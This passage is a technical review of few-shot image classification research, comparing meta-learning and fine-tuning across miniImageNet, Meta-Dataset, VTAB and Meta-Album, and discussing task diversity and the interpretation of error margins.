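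Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, tested how much a network trained with MAML adapts to each new task. They trained a small network with MAML, then froze its four convolutional layers during the test tasks so that only the final layer could change.

Freezing the features during adaptation lowered accuracy on miniImageNet only slightly, from 46.9% to 46.3% with one example per class and from 63.1% to 61.0% with five. Even when they weren't frozen, the features barely changed during a task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the convolutional layers before and after adaptation was above 0.9, while the final layer's was below 0.5.

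The researchers then removed the final layer too and compared the features of query and support images directly, as Matching Networks do. With a backbone from a simplified version of MAML, this scored 48.0% and 62.2%, about the same as full MAML, although the network was not trained during the test. They conclude that MAML succeeds by reusing features. They note that they mainly studied Omniglot and miniImageNet, so the finding may not hold where the existing features fit less well.

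If accuracy depends mostly on the features, a simpler way of training them might do just as well. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-12 as an ordinary classifier, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to the support pictures of each task. This scored 62.0% with one example per class and 79.6% with five, against 62.6% and 78.6% for MetaOptNet. Accuracy rose to 64.8% and 82.1% with self-distillation, in which a second, identical network learns to match both the first one's predicted probabilities and the true labels.

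Raghu and colleagues found that ordinary training gave worse features than MAML, with 54.4% against 61.5% in 5-shot tasks. But Tian and colleagues reached 71.6% with an ordinary classifier that also had only four layers. Their layers were wider, and they fitted a linear classifier to rescaled features instead of comparing pictures directly. Raghu's low figure is probably due more to the set-up than to ordinary training itself.

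Frozen features also did well on other kinds of image. Tian and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet alone and tested it on the ten collections of Meta-Dataset, where its accuracy averaged 68.0%. The best earlier results, chosen separately for each collection, averaged 60.9%. A method with a good enough backbone can therefore beat older methods on unfamiliar images without adapting it.

### Solving the tasks without labels

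Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019) hid the labels of the support images in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*. They suspected that a system could solve miniImageNet's tasks without these labels because the tasks always group images by kind of object. If a task might group shapes by outline, colour or border, nobody could know the right grouping without seeing labels.

They trained Prototypical Networks normally. In each test task, their method sorted the unlabelled support pictures by feature similarity into groups of equal size, then assigned each query to the nearest group. To score the result, they matched the groups to the true classes in whichever way best fitted the support pictures.

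The table compares this with ordinary Prototypical Networks on 5-way 5-shot tasks. All the networks have four layers. The last column shows how much of the accuracy above chance remains without labels.

| Training images | Test images | With labels | Without labels | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | Omniglot | 99.7% | 99.1% | 99% |
| miniImageNet | miniImageNet | 71.3% | 57.6% | 73% |
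| Birds | Birds | 75.3% | 66.1% | 83% |
| miniImageNet | Birds | 62.5% | 47.0% | 64% |

Labels make little difference on Omniglot and matter more on miniImageNet, although a deeper network still reached 69.9% on miniImageNet without them, compared with 80.5% with them.

The two bird results are the most useful here because both use pictures from the same collection. Labels added 9 points for a network trained on birds and 15 points for one trained on miniImageNet, and the difficulty of telling birds apart can't explain that difference. A network trained on birds already groups pictures largely by species, while one trained on general photographs does so less well and therefore has more to learn from the labels.

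The method gets some help from being given the number of groups and the fact that they are equal in size, and from scoring that uses the true labels to name the groups. Huang and colleagues therefore treat their accuracies as a baseline for what good features can achieve before a system learns anything from the labels.

### Adding adaptation at test time

When plain fine-tuning won on birds, Chen and colleagues suspected that the meta-learning methods had adapted too little to each new task. To check, they gave those methods more training on the support set:

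- For Matching Networks and Prototypical Networks, they froze the backbone and trained a new classifier on the support pictures.
- For MAML, they raised the number of training steps from a few to 100.
- For Relation Networks, they split the five labelled pictures of each class into three examples and two practice queries, and trained the comparison network on them.

Matching Networks and MAML improved a great deal, especially when trained on miniImageNet and tested on birds. Relation Networks gained less, and Prototypical Networks could even lose accuracy when the test images resembled the training images. Chen and colleagues attribute this loss to training the backbone with one rule for classifying queries and then using it with another.

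In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023), Luo, Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on a much larger scale. They trained backbones in many ways and paired each with several methods of adapting to a task. They tested these combinations on 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet and the nine Meta-Dataset collections other than ImageNet.

Replacing Matching Networks' classification rule with a linear classifier raised accuracy by 1.4 points on miniImageNet (from 69.5% to 70.9%) and by 3.4 points on the nine collections (from 55.6% to 59.0%). The same change raised Prototypical Networks' accuracy by less than a point in both cases. The later study did not find the harm that Chen and colleagues saw, perhaps because it rescaled every backbone's features in the same way.

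These changes leave the backbone frozen. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes earlier work on BOIL, a variant of MAML that changes its features for each task. When the test images came from a different dataset, BOIL did better than both MAML and the version that adapts only the final layer. This suggests that reusing features, which does little harm on miniImageNet, may be a poor strategy on other datasets.

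### Backgrounds as a shortcut

A network can recognise its training classes by the backgrounds they often appear against, such as branches for birds or beaches for shells, but relying on these backgrounds may mislead it when the classes change. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, tested this by cropping miniImageNet pictures by hand so that little more than the main object remained. They cropped 100 pictures from each of 27 base classes and 40 from each of the 20 test classes.

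When the test pictures were cropped, the accuracy of a network trained on uncropped pictures of all the base classes rose from 62.7% to 66.7% in 1-shot tasks and from 80.2% to 82.9% in 5-shot tasks. Cropping removes clutter and makes the object larger, so the gain alone doesn't prove that the network had learned a shortcut.

For that, the researchers also varied the training pictures, using the small hand-cropped set. The table gives 5-shot accuracy in per cent. "Mixed" means each training picture appeared cropped half the time.

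| Method | Training pictures | Original test pictures | Cropped test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | Original | 62.7 | 66.8 |
| Cosine classifier | Cropped | 60.9 | 68.7 |
| Cosine classifier | Mixed | 62.9 | 69.0 |
| Prototypical Networks | Original | 52.7 | 56.8 |
| Prototypical Networks | Cropped | 53.3 | 61.2 |
| Prototypical Networks | Mixed | 59.2 | 65.0 |

Networks trained on cropped pictures recognised cropped objects better than networks trained on the original pictures, which suggests that backgrounds had distracted the latter during training. But the cosine classifier did worse on original pictures after training only on crops, probably because it had never seen a small object in a complicated scene. Training on a mixture of cropped and original pictures avoided this drop in both 1-shot and 5-shot tasks.

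It is unclear whether backgrounds explain why one method overtakes another. Cropping the test pictures raised both methods by 4 points, so the gap between them stayed at 10 points. Mixed training helped Prototypical Networks much more than the other method and cut the gap on original pictures to under 4 points. But with only 2,700 training pictures, the mixture may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied.

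Cropping out the backgrounds did reverse the order of another pair of methods, *Exemplar* and the cosine classifier, although the classes and the source of the photographs stayed the same. Exemplar is a training method that, like SimCLR, relies on altered copies of pictures. In 1-shot tasks, it was 1.5 points behind the cosine classifier on the original pictures and 3.5 points ahead on the cropped ones.

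None of these tests used another kind of image, but the later study by Luo, Wu and colleagues included a backbone that Luo, Wei and colleagues had designed to focus on objects. With the same classification rule, this backbone beat an ordinary classifier's backbone by 1.0 point on miniImageNet and by 1.4 points on the nine other collections. The two backbones differ in other ways too, but because the gains are so small and similar, backgrounds are unlikely to be the main reason the rankings change.

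### Separating training from adaptation

The other explanations, feature reuse and too little adaptation, are compatible and may describe the same problem. If ready-made features are mostly enough to do well on miniImageNet, a method's scores there won't show that it adapts too little. That weakness will appear when the features no longer fit the images.

If methods lose their lead because meta-learning fits its practice tasks too closely, meta-learned features should fall further behind features from ordinary training when the kind of image changes, even if both use the same method of adaptation. If the cause is too little adaptation, the gap should mostly close once every backbone gets the same thorough fine-tuning.

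Luo, Wu and colleagues provide numbers for comparing the two. The table shows 5-shot accuracy, in per cent, for five ResNet-12 backbones trained on miniImageNet. "Averages" means assigning each query to the nearest class average, with no further training, and "tuned" means fine-tuning the whole network on the support set.

| How the backbone was trained | miniImageNet, averages | miniImageNet, tuned | Nine collections, averages | Nine collections, tuned |
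|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching Networks | 69.75 | 72.31 | 58.91 | 67.93 |
| Prototypical Networks | 74.99 | 79.62 | 63.71 | 74.23 |
| MetaOptNet | 77.69 | 81.44 | 65.81 | 74.96 |
| Ordinary classifier | 79.97 | 80.84 | 66.96 | 74.89 |
| Meta-Baseline | 79.85 | 81.42 | 67.28 | 75.04 |

Fine-tuning added between 1 and 5 points on miniImageNet, and between 8 and 11 on the other collections. An ordinary classifier with fine-tuning led standard Prototypical Networks by 5.9 points on miniImageNet and by 11.2 points elsewhere. That lead has two parts:

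lead = (ordinary, tuned − ordinary, averages) + (ordinary, averages − Prototypical, averages)

On miniImageNet, adaptation contributes 0.9 points to the lead and better features contribute 5.0. On the nine collections, adaptation contributes 7.9 points and better features contribute 3.3. So the lead grew because adaptation helped more, even though the advantage in features shrank. Measuring the gain from adaptation on the Prototypical Networks backbone instead gives the same pattern.

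This suggests that fine-tuning pulls ahead mainly because the other methods adapt too little. Overfitting to practice tasks still helps explain why some meta-learning methods have weaker features, but those features are already weaker on miniImageNet. Matching Networks remained about 7 points behind the ordinary classifier on the nine collections even after fine-tuning, so adaptation can't make up for every weak backbone.

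The eight ResNet-12 backbones tested on both sets of tasks ranked in almost the same order on each when all of them classified images using class averages. Only Meta-Baseline and the ordinary classifier, which scored nearly the same, changed places. A developer could therefore have relied on miniImageNet to choose a backbone, but it was a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would help that backbone.

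The choice of adaptation method can change which backbone ranks higher. A Prototypical Networks backbone trained on all of ImageNet was 0.9 points behind IER, a strong miniImageNet backbone, when both used class averages, but 0.9 points ahead after fine-tuning. Both differences exceed the margins of error, so Luo, Wu and colleagues' conclusion that training and adaptation "can be completely disentangled", meaning that the choice of one doesn't affect the ranking of the other, is slightly too strong. Adaptation affects the size of improvements even more. The ordinary classifier's lead over Prototypical Networks on the nine collections fell from 3.3 points to 0.7 when both were fine-tuned.

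The adaptation explanation also doesn't account for one earlier result. In the bird experiment of Chen and colleagues, fine-tuning with a frozen backbone increased its lead over Prototypical Networks from 0.6 points to 3.6. The nearest equivalent in the 2023 study, a linear classifier on frozen ordinary features, led by 5.0 points on miniImageNet but only 3.4 on the other collections. Averaging over nine collections may hide a larger lead on birds, or the difference may come from the backbones.

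### Why miniImageNet hid the benefit

Luo, Wu and colleagues found that when a whole network is fine-tuned on a few pictures, the backbone needs a much smaller learning rate (the size of each training step) than the new classifier. With separate rates, fine-tuning the ordinary classifier's backbone raised its 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet slightly, from 62.9% to 63.3%. Earlier work had usually given both the same rate, and before 2023 researchers had some reason to think that fine-tuning the whole network did harm. Tian and colleagues had compared their frozen backbone, which scored 61.1% on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, with a published score of 57.7% for a fine-tuned network of the same design, and they blamed the fine-tuning for the lower score.

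So even with good settings, fine-tuning helps little on the standard 1-shot test. On the nine other collections, it added 3.3 points with one example per class and 7.9 with five. Its advantage over class averages depended mainly on the total number of labelled pictures in a task. A miniImageNet task has 5 or 25, while tasks in the benchmark of Guo and colleagues have up to 250 and Meta-Dataset tasks often have several hundred.

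The number of examples probably also explains why MetaOptNet trailed Prototypical Networks with five examples per class and overtook them with 50. Using the same backbone for every method, Luo, Wu and colleagues found that linear classifiers, including MetaOptNet's, improved steadily as examples were added, while methods that compare queries with support images or class averages improved more slowly. This happened on ImageNet photographs as well as on sketches, so the number of examples can change the ranking even when the kind of image stays the same.

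The measured gains from fine-tuning may be somewhat larger than those in practice. Luo, Wu and colleagues chose the fine-tuning settings using validation tasks, which came from the same collections as the test tasks in every case except traffic signs. Someone with only 25 labelled pictures has no such tasks to tune on. Class averages need no tuning and usually take less than a second per task, while fine-tuning takes from several minutes to several hours.

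## Does a more varied set of tasks give a better measurement?

Most of the benefit of fine-tuning didn't show up on miniImageNet, partly because its tasks are so alike. An obvious remedy is a benchmark with more varied tasks. More varied training tasks may make a system better at learning new things, while more varied test tasks don't change the system but may make its score a better guide to how it will do elsewhere. Some of the newer benchmarks change both at once, which makes the two effects easy to confuse.

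### Why varied training should help

The theory, from Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin's *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020), assumes that every task has two parts. A representation h, which all tasks share, turns the input into a few useful features. A simple rule f, different for each task, then turns those features into an answer. The system learns h from t training tasks with n labelled examples each, then freezes h and learns a new f from m examples of the new task.

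Suppose a picture of a fruit has three measurable properties, roundness, redness and brightness, which vary independently. The tasks that matter depend only on roundness and redness, so the ideal representation keeps those two and drops brightness. Each task is a pair of weights on roundness and redness, so (1, 0) is a task about roundness alone and (0, 1) is a task about redness alone.

Now suppose every training task has the weights (1, 0). A system that keeps roundness and brightness makes the same number of errors on these tasks as one that keeps roundness and redness, so training doesn't favour either pair. If the new task is to separate red apples from green ones, the system that kept brightness instead of redness can only guess. Another ten million training pictures from these tasks wouldn't help, because none of the labels depend on redness.

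Tripuraneni and colleagues define diversity by how well the training tasks expose such mistakes. A set of training tasks has diversity ν if every possible representation satisfies

extra error on the worst new task ≤ (average extra error on the training tasks) / ν + ε

where "extra" means compared with the true representation and ε is a small allowance. When the task rules are linear, as with the fruit, ν depends on the smallest eigenvalue of AᵀA/t, where each row of A holds the weights of one training task. In the fruit example this is simply the smaller of two shares, the share of tasks about roundness and the share about redness. An even split gives 0.5, a split of 99 to 1 gives 0.01, and training on roundness alone gives 0.

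Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the error of the whole procedure is

(1/ν) √((C(H) + t·C(F)) / (nt)) + √(C(F) / m)

Here C(H) and C(F) measure how complicated the representation and the task rules can be. The second term shows why few-shot learning is possible. With a good representation, the new examples only have to determine a simple rule. The first term is the error from learning the representation. Changing the split from even to 99 to 1 makes this term 50 times larger, and offsetting that would take 2,500 times as many examples per training task. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the effect may be smaller in real systems.

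Diversity in this sense means that the training tasks cover whatever the new tasks need. If a new task depends on colour, a thousand very different training tasks that never involve colour have no diversity for it. The theory also assumes that all tasks draw their inputs from the same distribution, so it applies to new classes in the same kind of picture but doesn't directly cover a move from photographs to X-rays.

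### How varied miniImageNet is

To put a number on a benchmark's variety, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, measured how much its tasks differ from one another. They take a fixed network, called the probe, and fit a new last layer to a task. For each weight in the probe they then compute how strongly the predictions react to a small change in it (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix). Two tasks that depend on the same weights get similar lists of numbers. The diversity coefficient of a benchmark B is the average distance between two of its tasks,

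div(B) = E[d(F(D₁), F(D₂))]

where D₁ and D₂ are the pictures of two different tasks, F(D) is the list for a task, and d is one minus the cosine similarity. Coarsity, by contrast, compares the classes inside a single task.

Across the 124,750 pairs formed from 500 tasks, the coefficient for miniImageNet was between 0.062 and 0.117, depending on the probe. For CIFAR-FS, it was between 0.064 and 0.103. Miranda and colleagues call these values low because the scale runs from 0 to 1.

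A distance of 1 is a weak standard for comparison. All the numbers in the lists are zero or positive, so two tasks can be at distance 1 only if they depend on entirely separate weights, which is unlikely for image tasks. It would help to know the coefficient for a clearly varied set of tasks, such as a mixture of satellite images, handwriting and X-rays, but the study measured only the two benchmarks and some artificial data. The choice of probe also matters, since miniImageNet came out as more varied than CIFAR-FS with probes pretrained on ImageNet but less varied with untrained probes.

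They then compared MAML with plain fine-tuning, which they call transfer learning. Both methods used the same network and optimizer and trained until they stopped improving. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks with a small network, MAML scored 62.4% and transfer learning 60.1%, each with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The two also performed about equally in most other comparisons, including those using networks with only four filters per layer, but transfer learning did worse in one.

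Miranda and colleagues suggest that low diversity explains the tie, but two low-diversity benchmarks can't show this without a more diverse one for comparison. The tie also depends on the set-up. Chen and colleagues likewise gave every method the same backbone, but found plain fine-tuning more than 8 points ahead of MAML with a ResNet-18.

The only highly diverse tasks were artificial ones, in which the system has to work out which of several bell-shaped distributions a point came from. As these tasks became more varied, transfer learning pulled ahead of MAML. Many would expect the opposite, since meta-learning is meant to adapt quickly to varied tasks. An earlier version of the work, *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021), conjectured that meta-learning would succeed when diversity was higher but not too high, though the artificial tasks gave no sign of such a range.

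### Changing the variety of the training tasks

A more direct test is to vary the training tasks and keep the test tasks fixed. *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning* (Kumar, Deleu and Bengio, 2022) does this with six meta-learning methods and eight ways of picking training tasks. The table gives 5-way 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet, in per cent, for four of the methods and four of the ways of picking tasks. In CNAPs, a second network adjusts part of the backbone for each task.

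| Training tasks | MAML | Prototypical Networks | MetaOptNet | CNAPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random classes each time (the usual way) | 48.9 | 48.6 | 55.0 | 64.5 |
| The same five classes throughout | 36.7 | 37.8 | 36.6 | 46.5 |
| The same batch of tasks throughout | 48.8 | 47.3 | 53.5 | 60.9 |
| Classes chosen to be unlike each other | 48.1 | 47.2 | 52.7 | 63.3 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that task diversity doesn't seem to benefit the models. Training on the same five classes throughout greatly reduced accuracy, even though the images of those classes kept changing. But repeating a single batch of tasks did little harm to most methods, and choosing more varied classes than usual slightly lowered accuracy for all six methods.

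The repeated batch was more varied than it sounds. For most methods it held 32 tasks of five classes each, and 32 random tasks include about 59 of miniImageNet's 64 training classes. CNAPs, which lost the most, had batches of 16 tasks, which include only about 47 classes. The result is more convincing on tieredImageNet, where 32 tasks include only about 130 of the 351 training classes, yet Prototypical Networks lost just 1.1 points and MAML 1.5.

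Their "more diverse" tasks also differ from what Miranda and colleagues measured. The script picked five classes as unlike each other as possible, which makes each task coarser and probably easier. A system that practises only coarse distinctions, such as lions from school buses, may learn less about fine ones, so a small loss is not surprising.

The conclusion holds up worst where the training images were most varied. Kumar and colleagues also trained on the many sources of Meta-Dataset and tested on traffic signs, which none of those sources included. Repeating one batch of 16 tasks, with at most 80 classes, lowered the accuracy of CNAPs from 52.8% to 39.7%, Reptile (a simpler relative of MAML) from 48.9% to 41.6%, and Matching Networks from 39.6% to 34.1%. The other three methods changed by less than 2 points, but one of them, MAML, had hardly learned anything and scored only about 25%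 either way.

A few dozen tasks can be enough when all the images are alike, but not when they come from many sources. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026), which used time series instead of images, compared ordinary sampling with a scheme that reduced repeated practice on similar tasks. Accuracy depended more on how closely the training tasks resembled the test tasks than on how varied they were.

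### Meta-Dataset

Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) made the best-known attempt at a more varied test, *Meta-Dataset*. They thought Omniglot and miniImageNet had almost stopped being useful as benchmarks, because recent methods scored about the same on them when the networks were of similar size. *Meta-Dataset* combines ten existing collections: ImageNet, Omniglot, aircraft, birds, textures, quick sketches, fungi, flowers, traffic signs and MSCOCO (everyday objects cut out of larger photographs).

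Traffic signs and MSCOCO are used only for testing. The other eight collections each split their classes into roughly 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. ImageNet's split follows the WordNet hierarchy, with the 158 classes under "carnivore" going to validation, the 130 under "device" to testing, and the remaining 712 to training.

A script builds each task in the following steps:

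1. It picks one of the collections at random. All classes in the task come from that collection.
2. It picks the classes. For most collections it draws a number between 5 and 50 and takes that many classes at random. For ImageNet it picks a point in the hierarchy and takes the classes below it, up to 50, so some tasks are fine-grained and others coarse. For Omniglot it keeps to one alphabet.
3. It sets aside the queries, with the same number for every class and at most ten.
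4. It decides on the total number of labelled examples. Each class offers what it has left, up to 100 pictures, and the script multiplies the offers by a random fraction between 0 and 1. The total can't exceed 500.
5. It divides this total among the classes roughly in proportion to their size.

If S is the support set, N the number of classes and R_c the share of class c, the number of labelled examples for that class is

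k_c = ⌊R_c (|S| − N)⌋ + 1

so every class gets at least one. The shares include a random factor between a half and two. Take five kinds of flower with 250, 100, 80, 50 and 40 pictures, a random fraction of 0.1, and no random factors in the shares. After ten queries per class, the offers add up to 33 examples, and the classes end up with 14, 6, 5, 3 and 3.

This removes several of miniImageNet's artificial features, including the fixed five classes and the equal numbers of labelled examples. The queries are still balanced across classes, so a transductive method that relies on equal numbers keeps its unfair advantage. The support sets can also be large for a few-shot test. With 27 large classes, the support set reaches the cap of 500 pictures about four times out of five, which gives an average of more than 18 labelled pictures per class.

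### More training sources, same results elsewhere

Triantafillou and colleagues trained each of seven methods twice, once on ImageNet alone and once on all eight training sources. The table gives the percentage accuracy of two of them. Their fine-tuning baseline can adjust the whole network.

| Test images | Prototypical Networks, ImageNet only | Prototypical Networks, all sources | Fine-tuning, ImageNet only | Fine-tuning, all sources |
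|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50.5 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 43.1 |
| Omniglot | 60.0 | 79.6 | 60.9 | 71.1 |
| Aircraft | 53.1 | 71.1 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Birds | 68.8 | 67.0 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 65.2 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| Sketches | 49.0 | 64.9 | 42.6 | 47.1 |
| Fungi | 39.7 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 38.2 |
| Flowers | 85.3 | 86.9 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Traffic signs (never in training) | 47.1 | 46.5 | 66.8 | 66.7 |
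| MSCOCO (never in training) | 41.0 | 39.9 | 34.9 | 35.2 |

Training on the extra sources helped all seven methods on Omniglot, sketches and aircraft. Triantafillou and colleagues say these three collections look least like ImageNet. The extra training included other classes from these collections, so the improvement is the benefit of same-domain training that Galan-Cuenca and colleagues measured. But all seven methods got worse on ImageNet itself.

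More varied training gave no consistent gain on the two collections that never appeared in training, which are the fairest test of whether variety produces a better general learner. On MSCOCO, six of the seven methods lost accuracy. On traffic signs, three improved, one stayed level and three got worse. This fits the theory that variety helps only by covering what the new task needs, since training on sketches and fungi apparently teaches little about telling road signs apart.

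Which method ranks higher depends on the image collection, and a single summary figure hides this. Triantafillou and colleagues recommend ranking the methods on each collection and averaging the ranks. With ImageNet training, Prototypical Networks and fine-tuning had similar average ranks, 2.65 and 2.9. But fine-tuning was 20 points ahead on traffic signs and 16 ahead on aircraft, while Prototypical Networks were 11 points ahead on birds. For someone working with a particular kind of image, the result on the most similar collection is a better guide than the average.

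A wide range of test images also doesn't protect against poor tuning. Shortly before publication, someone suggested that the team try a larger step size when MAML adapts to a task. Changing it from 0.01 to about 0.1 raised MAML's accuracy by 14 points on average over the ten collections. Until then, the small step size had made MAML look like a poor method on all ten.

### Two varied benchmarks that disagree

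Researchers who pretrain large networks had meanwhile built their own varied test, the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). It has 19 tasks in three groups: natural photographs, specialised images such as satellite and medical pictures, and structured tasks such as counting the objects in a scene or judging their orientation. Meta-learning researchers used Meta-Dataset instead, so nobody knew how the two communities' best methods compared.

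In 2021, Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, in *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches*, merged the two into VTAB+MD. They made ImageNet a training source only and removed one overlapping collection from each side, which left eight test collections from Meta-Dataset and 18 VTAB tasks. The preprint, *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021), has the full results. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, for six systems:

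- CrossTransformers, a meta-learning method that matches parts of a query picture with parts of the support pictures;
- SUR, which trains a separate backbone on each of seven sources and decides for each task how much weight to give each one;
- Prototypical Networks;
- the fine-tuning baseline from Meta-Dataset;
- Big Transfer, which is ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning, in a small version and a large one.

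| System | Training images | Meta-Dataset | VTAB, all | VTAB, natural | VTAB, specialised | VTAB, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossTransformers | ImageNet | 71.6 | 50.5 | 61.1 | 67.3 | 34.1 |
| SUR | Seven sources | 71.0 | 42.9 | 49.0 | 61.2 | 29.2 |
| Prototypical Networks | ImageNet | 53.8 | 42.0 | 46.9 | 59.5 | 29.6 |
| Meta-Dataset's fine-tuning | ImageNet | 63.2 | 56.1 | 52.8 | 73.5 | 49.9 |
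| Big Transfer, small | ImageNet | 68.0 | 62.9 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 53.1 |
| Big Transfer, large | 300 million images | 79.4 | 70.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

Apart from the large network, CrossTransformers and SUR were the best systems on Meta-Dataset. On VTAB, the small version of Big Transfer beat CrossTransformers by 12 points and SUR by 20. Both benchmarks are far more varied than miniImageNet, but they rank the same systems in opposite orders.

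An average over a mixed benchmark depends on the mixture. If w is the share of tasks that come from Meta-Dataset, the average for a method m is

w · A(m, Meta-Dataset) + (1 − w) · A(m, VTAB)

CrossTransformers beats the small Big Transfer network when w is above 0.78 and loses when w is below it. Nobody chose the number of collections in either benchmark to reflect how often people need each kind of task, so there is no particular reason to treat an average over all the collections as realistic.

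The structured tasks account for about two-thirds of the 12-point gap between CrossTransformers and the small Big Transfer network. On natural photographs the gap is 5 points. A structured task such as judging the angle of a shape is a fair test of whether a system can learn something unfamiliar, but most people wouldn't call it recognising objects, and it has little relevance for someone sorting photographs.

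The same pattern appears with a stronger meta-learning method. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) reports 73.9% on the Meta-Dataset part, 2.4 points more than a small Big Transfer network that used larger images than the network in the table did. On VTAB, the method was 13 points behind that Big Transfer network overall, 3 points behind on natural photographs and 22 points behind on structured tasks.

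### Whether VTAB is a few-shot test

Every VTAB task in this comparison has 1,000 labelled pictures. A task with two classes therefore has 500 of each, and fine-tuning gains most from large support sets. The scene-recognition task Sun397 has 397 classes, so each gets only about 2.5 pictures. CrossTransformers scored 24.8% on it, SUR 27.5% and the small Big Transfer network 27.1%, so Big Transfer's lead of 12 to 20 points almost disappeared. One task is weak evidence, and Big Transfer still led CrossTransformers by 12 points on CIFAR-100, which has about ten pictures per class. Even so, some of the meta-learners' poor results on VTAB are probably due to the number of examples rather than the kind of image.

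The tuning also favoured Big Transfer. The team chose its step size and training length using labelled pictures from the VTAB tasks themselves, but chose the other systems' settings on Meta-Dataset's validation tasks. This can't explain all of the results, because Meta-Dataset's own fine-tuning baseline had no such help and still beat CrossTransformers on VTAB by more than 5 points, with a smaller network and smaller pictures.

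### Where the largest network falls behind

The large Big Transfer network had the highest averages on both halves of the benchmark, but it trailed the best system, SUR, by 16 points on Omniglot (76.5% against 92.8%) and by 10 on sketches (71.3% against 81.7%). SUR had backbones trained on similar images, from other Omniglot alphabets and other sketches. CrossTransformers trained only on ImageNet and still scored 84.6% on Omniglot. Its lead over Big Transfer on sketches, at 73.3%, is within the margin of error.

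Dumoulin and colleagues emphasise drawings and characters, but the large network also did poorly on traffic signs. It scored 69.1%, against 80.1% for CrossTransformers and about 85% for Meta-Dataset's fine-tuning baseline. The same network scored 76.2% when it had trained only on ImageNet. Training on 300 million images therefore seems to have made it worse at traffic signs, although the margins of error of about 5 points leave some doubt.

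They also tested why the large collection helps on some tasks. They removed all classes related to aircraft, birds and fungi, about 3% of the 300 million training images, and trained a medium-sized network on the rest. Accuracy fell from 87.1% to 73.1% on aircraft and from 92.5% to 79.2% on birds, and barely changed on fungi. Removing only exact copies of test pictures made no difference. Part of the benefit of a huge training set therefore comes from classes closely related to the test classes, just as training on 100 other bird species helped in the experiment of Sbai and colleagues.

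### Smaller suites with more domains

Meta-Dataset is unwieldy, with 53 million images that take up 210 gigabytes, according to Ullah, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues (2022). Their *Meta-Album* is a lighter alternative with 40 image collections in ten domains: large animals, small animals, plants, plant diseases, microscopy, satellite and aerial images, vehicles, manufacturing, human actions and printed characters. The middle of its three sizes has about 221,000 images, 40 per class, and takes up 3.9 gigabytes.

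Each domain has several collections, so a researcher can see whether a method fails on microscopy in general or only on one set of bacteria. Ullah and colleagues also avoided collections that developers already knew well, such as ImageNet and Omniglot. They keep some collections secret for competitions and publish them afterwards, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test.

Ullah and colleagues accepted a collection into Meta-Album only if a baseline method scored within a set range on it, because very easy or very hard tasks don't separate the competitors. That is sensible for a competition, but it makes the benchmark less useful for judging absolute accuracy. The average score partly reflects the range they chose, and it can't show how often real tasks are hopeless or trivial. They recommend Meta-Album for basic research and advise against using it to create products.

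Meta Omnium, from 2023, includes tasks besides classification, such as outlining objects and locating key points in a picture, so a method has to produce different kinds of answers as well as handle different images.

All of these suites consist mainly of datasets that researchers had already published. Triantafillou and colleagues chose their datasets because they were free, easy to obtain and varied in subject. Someone had usually cleaned the pictures, checked the labels and fixed the list of classes long before the few-shot test. A person starting with five photographs of a new product has not done that work.

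Recent papers still don't use one standard suite. In 2026 Zhao, Liu and colleagues used collections from the 2019 benchmark of Guo and colleagues, while Galan-Cuenca and colleagues and Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues each assembled their own set. A newer suite, FEWTRANS, is used to compare ways of adapting large pretrained models. Averages from papers like these rarely cover the same tasks, so comparing two methods usually requires finding individual collections that both papers include.

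## How far can small differences between scores be trusted?

Even on the same image collection, competing methods are often only a point or two apart. Researchers usually report a margin of error with each score, and readers tend to accept a lead when the margins don't overlap. In Chen and colleagues' bird experiment, for example, plain fine-tuning scored 65.57 ± 0.70 and Prototypical Networks scored 62.02 ± 0.70.

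### What the margin covers

Both scores are averages over 600 tasks. If σ is the standard deviation of the accuracies on single tasks and n is the number of tasks, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 σ / √n

This interval shows the uncertainty of the average. If the team drew many sets of 600 tasks from the same bird pictures and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average over all possible tasks. By that standard, fine-tuning's lead of 3.55 points is unlikely to come from the choice of tasks.

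Someone who wants to tell five species apart has only one task, so the spread between tasks matters more to them. Rearranging the formula gives

σ = 0.70 × √600 / 1.96 ≈ 8.7 points

If the accuracies follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie within 1.96σ of the average, so this user's result could plausibly land anywhere from 48% to 83%. Some of that spread comes from the small number of queries. With 80 queries and a true accuracy of 66%, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 5 points. Removing this effect leaves a standard deviation of about 7 points, which puts the user's long-run accuracy between about 52% and 79%.

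Running more tasks shrinks the margin but not the spread across tasks, as seen in the miniImageNet scores of Snell and colleagues and of Bertinetto and colleagues. The two are easy to confuse. *Few-Shot Learning Pipeline for Monkeypox Skin Disease Classification Using CNN Feature Extractors* (2026) averages over 100 tasks and describes its margin as capturing the variability across tasks, but with that many tasks the standard deviation is about five times the margin.

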